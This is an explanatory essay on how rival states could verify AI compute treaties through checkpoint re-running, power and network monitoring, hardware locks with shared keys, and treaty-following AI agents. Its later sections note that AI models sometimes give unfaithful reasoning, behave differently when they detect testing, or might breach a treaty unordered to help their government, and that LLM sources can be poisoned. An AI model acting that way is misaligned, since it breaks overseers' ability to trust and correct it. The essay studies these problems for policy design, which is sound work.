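Inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre is off, but most agreements would let data centres keep running, because chips that can train a forbidden model also have permitted uses, such as answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. State A would then need evidence of what state B's chips are computing, and B would want to provide it without revealing its designs or helping A choose targets. Researchers have proposed instruments that check what chips are doing, locks that let each state switch off the other's chips, and AI agents that refuse to help break a treaty. If these worked, A would have less reason to consider sabotage.

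### What would convince a suspicious state

In most schemes, B first declares its workloads, meaning the jobs its chips have done or will do. A then checks whether the declaration is accurate and complete.

The most direct test is to re-run samples of the training. During a permitted training run, B saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data, and gives A a hash of each copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so B cannot rewrite its records later without being detected, and A learns nothing about the model from it. Inspectors then pick some intervals at random, repeat the computation on a machine that both sides trust, and compare the results. If B falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, 60 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it, but if B falsified only 1 per cent, inspectors would need about 300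 checks for the same chance.

A match proves that B did the declared work, but B may have done something else too. Inspectors therefore also have to account for the chips' time. If B says a job took ten hours and the repeat takes six on the same number of chips, B must explain the other four hours. Even small gaps matter, because a data centre of 100,000 H100 chips could pass the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's drafts in less than five days using 5 per cent of its capacity, or in about 23 days using 1 per cent.

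Network records would help close these gaps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device, not yet designed in detail, that would hash and timestamp all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. If B claimed that its chips had been running a model to answer users' requests, A could ask B to show that the requests and answers matched the recorded traffic.

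Power measurements could provide a separate check, because training and serving tend to draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the current flowing into individual chips. Its test data come from Nvidia's H200 chips and include training that the researchers hid inside workloads declared as serving. Hidden training is the right case to test, but a government could disguise it in ways the researchers had not tried.

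Another approach is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, since large training runs need much faster exchange than serving models to users does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds the idea promising and probably possible with existing technology, but warns that developers could split a training run across several small data centres and are getting better at it.

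| Check | What it can show | Main weakness | What exists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether anyone adds, moves or opens chips | They cannot see a computation | Data centres already have cameras, and nuclear inspectors use similar methods |
| Power and network measurements | Whether activity fits the declared work | B can disguise its activity | Ordinary meters and network taps exist, but versions for a treaty are still research |
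| Re-running samples | Whether B did the declared work | It needs full records and a trusted machine | Developers can repeat their own computations, but rival states have no shared system |
| Records kept by the chip | What software ran, and for how long | B might break into the chip | Some commercial chips can sign a report on their own software, but not one secure enough for rival states |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines several layers of checks like these, so that B would have to defeat more than one. It also borrows a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare a nuclear plant with its plans. Doing the same at a data centre could reveal a hidden room full of chips.

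Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight verification proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. They expect that continuous access for inspectors, combined with cameras, measurements and re-running, would be enough at declared sites, because the operator can cut the power if doubts remain. MIRI's November draft has a similar rule that keeps hardware off if inspectors cannot verify its use. This would simplify a dispute over evidence, because B would have to show what its chips had been doing or leave them off, and A would not have to prove that B had trained a forbidden model. But B's own staff would control the switch, so the rule would work only if B obeyed it.

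Undeclared sites are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can usually find a facility with 10,000 H100s, which uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, yet it could pass the 10^24 limit in about 23 days. If B were hiding its chips, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them might escape notice.

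Sales records can narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A might therefore be satisfied about every data centre B had declared but still be unsure whether B had chips elsewhere in the country.

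### A key to each other's chips

A lock on AI chips could make one party stop breaching the agreement, while good evidence would only tell the other about the breach. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure containing an AI chip and a second, smaller processor that can report on the chip's work or block it. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests chips that need regular authorisation to keep working, though it does not expect them to be perfectly secure.

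Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine how rival states could share control of such locks. In a simple version with two states:

1. The factory stores a public key from each government in every chip's guarding processor. Each government keeps the matching private key secret.
2. Both governments use their private keys to sign an operating licence, which lasts for a fixed period.
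3. Each chip checks the two signatures and runs until the licence expires.
4. If either government refuses to sign the next licence, the chips in both countries lock.

A narrower version would apply only to the largest training runs, leaving ordinary uses of AI unaffected. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that would need several parties' signatures before such a run could begin. Aarne and Petrie compare a mutual veto to MAIM, with the advantage that it requires no physical attacks.

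No two states share keys like this today, though Finke hopes they eventually will. States would find it hard to trust the locks. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied installing any. Shared keys would require China to knowingly accept a much more powerful form of foreign control.

### A dispute over the keys

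Suppose licences last 30 days, and on the third day A sees signs of a forbidden training run in B. A can refuse to sign the next licence, but B's chips will keep working for another 27 days, long enough for 100,000 H100s to perform more than 100 times the 10^24 FLOP limit. To stop the run before it reached the limit, each licence would have to last less than about five and a half hours. With licences that short, a broken cable or a computer fault could shut down AI services in both countries.

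Aarne and Petrie mention lifetimes of one to three months, which suit updating rules better than stopping a training run already under way. The chips could instead refuse any large training run unless both governments had approved it. But the guarding processor would have to recognise the run, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that a program on the chip could correctly classify every possible computation as dangerous or not.

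When the licence expires, A's own chips stop as well. This discourages false accusations, but it has less effect on the country with fewer chips. If B has ten times as many chips as A, a shutdown might cost B $1 billion a day and A only $100 million, so A could afford to stop both countries' chips on fairly weak evidence, or on none.

A might also use the shutdown to demand something unrelated, such as lower tariffs. Aarne and Petrie see some value in this leverage, because a state that was behind could make the leader slow down or share its technology. But they also worry that one government could threaten to disable everyone's chips unless its demands were met. They suggest letting some of the governments extend an existing licence without the others. With only two governments, this does not work, because A can still block the extension unless one signature is enough, in which case B can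 extend its own licence and A loses its veto.

A third key-holder, perhaps a group of smaller states, could break the tie between A and B. Both would then depend on an outsider's vote, an arrangement Washington and Moscow never accepted in their consultative commissions. Any two key-holders could also act together against the third.

A shutdown would do less harm if some uses could never be blocked. Aarne and Petrie suggest that small clusters should always work, along with models that the parties have already approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved model while A and B argued. Aarne and Petrie admit that these exceptions would be very hard to build into the first versions.

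Chips without locks would limit what A could achieve. Existing ones would have to stay under ordinary inspection until they wore out, and B might have hidden some of them. B could also move chips to a secret site and claim they were lost in transit. A could refuse to license those chips if they had working locks, but the refusal would have no effect if B had learned to remove the locks.

A could be worse off with locks than without them if B secretly finds a way to run its own chips without a licence. If B then refuses to sign the next licence, the locks A helped build will shut down A's chips while B's keep working.

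Aarne and Petrie propose several defences. Each side could make its own guarding processor, and a chip would run only if both processors allowed it. Each side could also build one layer of the enclosure. Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. Examining one device in a thousand would give them about a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one altered device if B had altered 1,000, but less than a 10 per cent chance if B had altered 100. A hundred chips would be too few to train a large model quickly, but one altered chip might be enough to steal a trained model.

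They also use a simple model to ask whether either side would want to break an agreement. Staying in the agreement is worth 1, and winning an AI race is worth U. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the state that breaks the agreement first would win a race that avoided catastrophe, both sides stay in if:

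U × (1 − d) × w < 1

With U at 1.5 and d at 0.1, neither side breaks the agreement unless w is above about 0.74. With U at 2, the threshold drops to about 0.56. Aarne and Petrie also write that the agreement is stable for any w if d is above 1/U, but their formula gives 1 − 1/U. The difference is large when winning is very valuable. If U is 10, their formula requires d, the risk of catastrophe, to be above 90 per cent, while 1/U would require only 10 per cent.

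The model treats the two sides as equals, which may make the agreement look more stable than it would be. A state that was far ahead might expect an 80 per cent chance of winning. With U at 1.5 and d at 0.1, leaving would be worth 1.08 to that state, so it would leave even though its weaker rival would prefer to stay.

Locks do not necessarily make breaking the agreement less attractive. If the parties only monitor each other, A can restart its own training as soon as it detects a breach. If both sides' chips have locks and B has secretly learned to defeat them, A may need much longer to unlock its own chips, which raises w for B. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on monitoring would probably be more stable. Locks would be better if a few hours of cheating could give B a decisive advantage, but Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in 2025.

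Shared keys are a form of leverage. A shutdown kills far fewer people than an air strike, and the two governments can reverse it in minutes once they settle the dispute, so A could use a shutdown earlier and with less risk of war. But A and B would still have to decide when a government may withhold its signature, and A would need some other response if B removed the locks.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

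Governments may soon rely on AI agents to write code, manage data centres and plan military operations. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that carry out a state's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty.

The proposal responds to the danger of AI agents that are loyal to a government but ignore the law. A human official who receives an illegal order might refuse it, tell a journalist or worry about prosecution, but such an agent would be much less likely to do so. It might also break a treaty without an order if it judged that this would help its government. Other states could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, and would probably assume that someone had.

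In the article's simplest version, a treaty-following agent would reason in writing before it acted. It would look for treaty provisions that the action might breach and compare plausible readings of them. If the text was unclear, it could consult other legal sources, including rulings by a body the treaty had set up. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse to act if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed.

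Suppose an official in B tells an AI agent to carry out the four merged runs from the opening example. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires an interpreter to read a treaty's words in context and in the light of its object and purpose. Applying that rule, the agent might refuse because merging the models would defeat the purpose of the limit, and A and B would then not have to argue about it.

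The official could get around this by giving each run to a different agent and the merging to a fifth. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that when agents work in groups, each may conclude that its own step is lawful even though the combined result is not. The official could also ask human engineers to do the work.

Current AI systems are not ready for this role. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, an international law contest for students. The entries received average to superior scores, but judges found the legal analysis weak. AI models also sometimes give reasons that do not reflect how they reached an answer, and some behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The article accepts that today's agents are too unreliable and mainly discusses more capable ones that may follow.

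### Whose reading the agents follow

Agents could apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules of interpretation, which require considering the treaty's text and purpose, later agreements between the parties, and how the parties have applied the treaty. B could exploit this by filling the internet with false accounts of that practice. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a pro-Russian network that published as many as 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. The parties could reduce this risk by having agents rely only on an authenticated collection of documents.

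That would not stop A and B from reading the same documents differently. A government's lawyers usually look for a defensible reading that favours their employer, and according to the article, states would want the same from their agents. B's agents might allow the merged model while A's refused to make one. The article suggests that parties might accept small differences in order to cooperate, but this one would not be small, because it would let B build a model that A's agents would refuse to build.

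The other option is to write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and appoint a tribunal whose rulings the agents must follow. The tribunal could decide hypothetical cases in advance, such as whether four merged runs count as one. Every agent could then apply the ruling immediately, which would be an improvement on a court that takes years to hear a case.

The parties would still have to agree on the judges. If B disliked a ruling, it could refuse to appoint new members, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body, or stop its agents from following the tribunal. The article acknowledges that states might leave if a tribunal moved too far from what they had intended, and argues that other treaties have these problems too. That is true, but it means that treaty-following agents could apply a settled interpretation without resolving who has the authority to make one.

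### Checking the other side's agents

A would also need to know that B's agents follow the treaty. B could publish the instructions it gives them, but A could not be sure that B used those instructions in practice. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests checking that the model running in B's data centres is an unaltered copy of one that both sides have approved. Agents could also connect regularly to a certified server, where another AI system would compare a random sample of their legal judgements with its own.

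These checks would bring back the problem of undeclared chips. B could show A thousands of well-behaved agents while running a few unrestricted ones in a hidden data centre, or letting a private company run them. A few might be enough to plan a cyberattack, so the hidden site could be much smaller than one for training a large model. The article recognises that its proposal replaces one verification problem with others. A would worry less about the orders B's officials gave to approved agents, but more about whether B had other agents.

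B might also deny responsibility if one of its agents broke the treaty. International law is unclear on when an AI agent's conduct counts as the conduct of the state that uses it. The article recommends that the treaty make each state responsible for its agents and name the agents it covers. Naming them would also prevent an agent from reasoning that the treaty binds only states.

Treaty-following agents would be most useful to a government that wanted to comply but could not supervise every ministry and contractor. This is the kind of government the managerial view describes, and an agent that refused unlawful orders could prevent many accidental breaches. It would do less to restrain leaders who had decided to cheat, because they could change its instructions or use a different agent. A would then have to find the breach by other means and would still need a way to make B stop.
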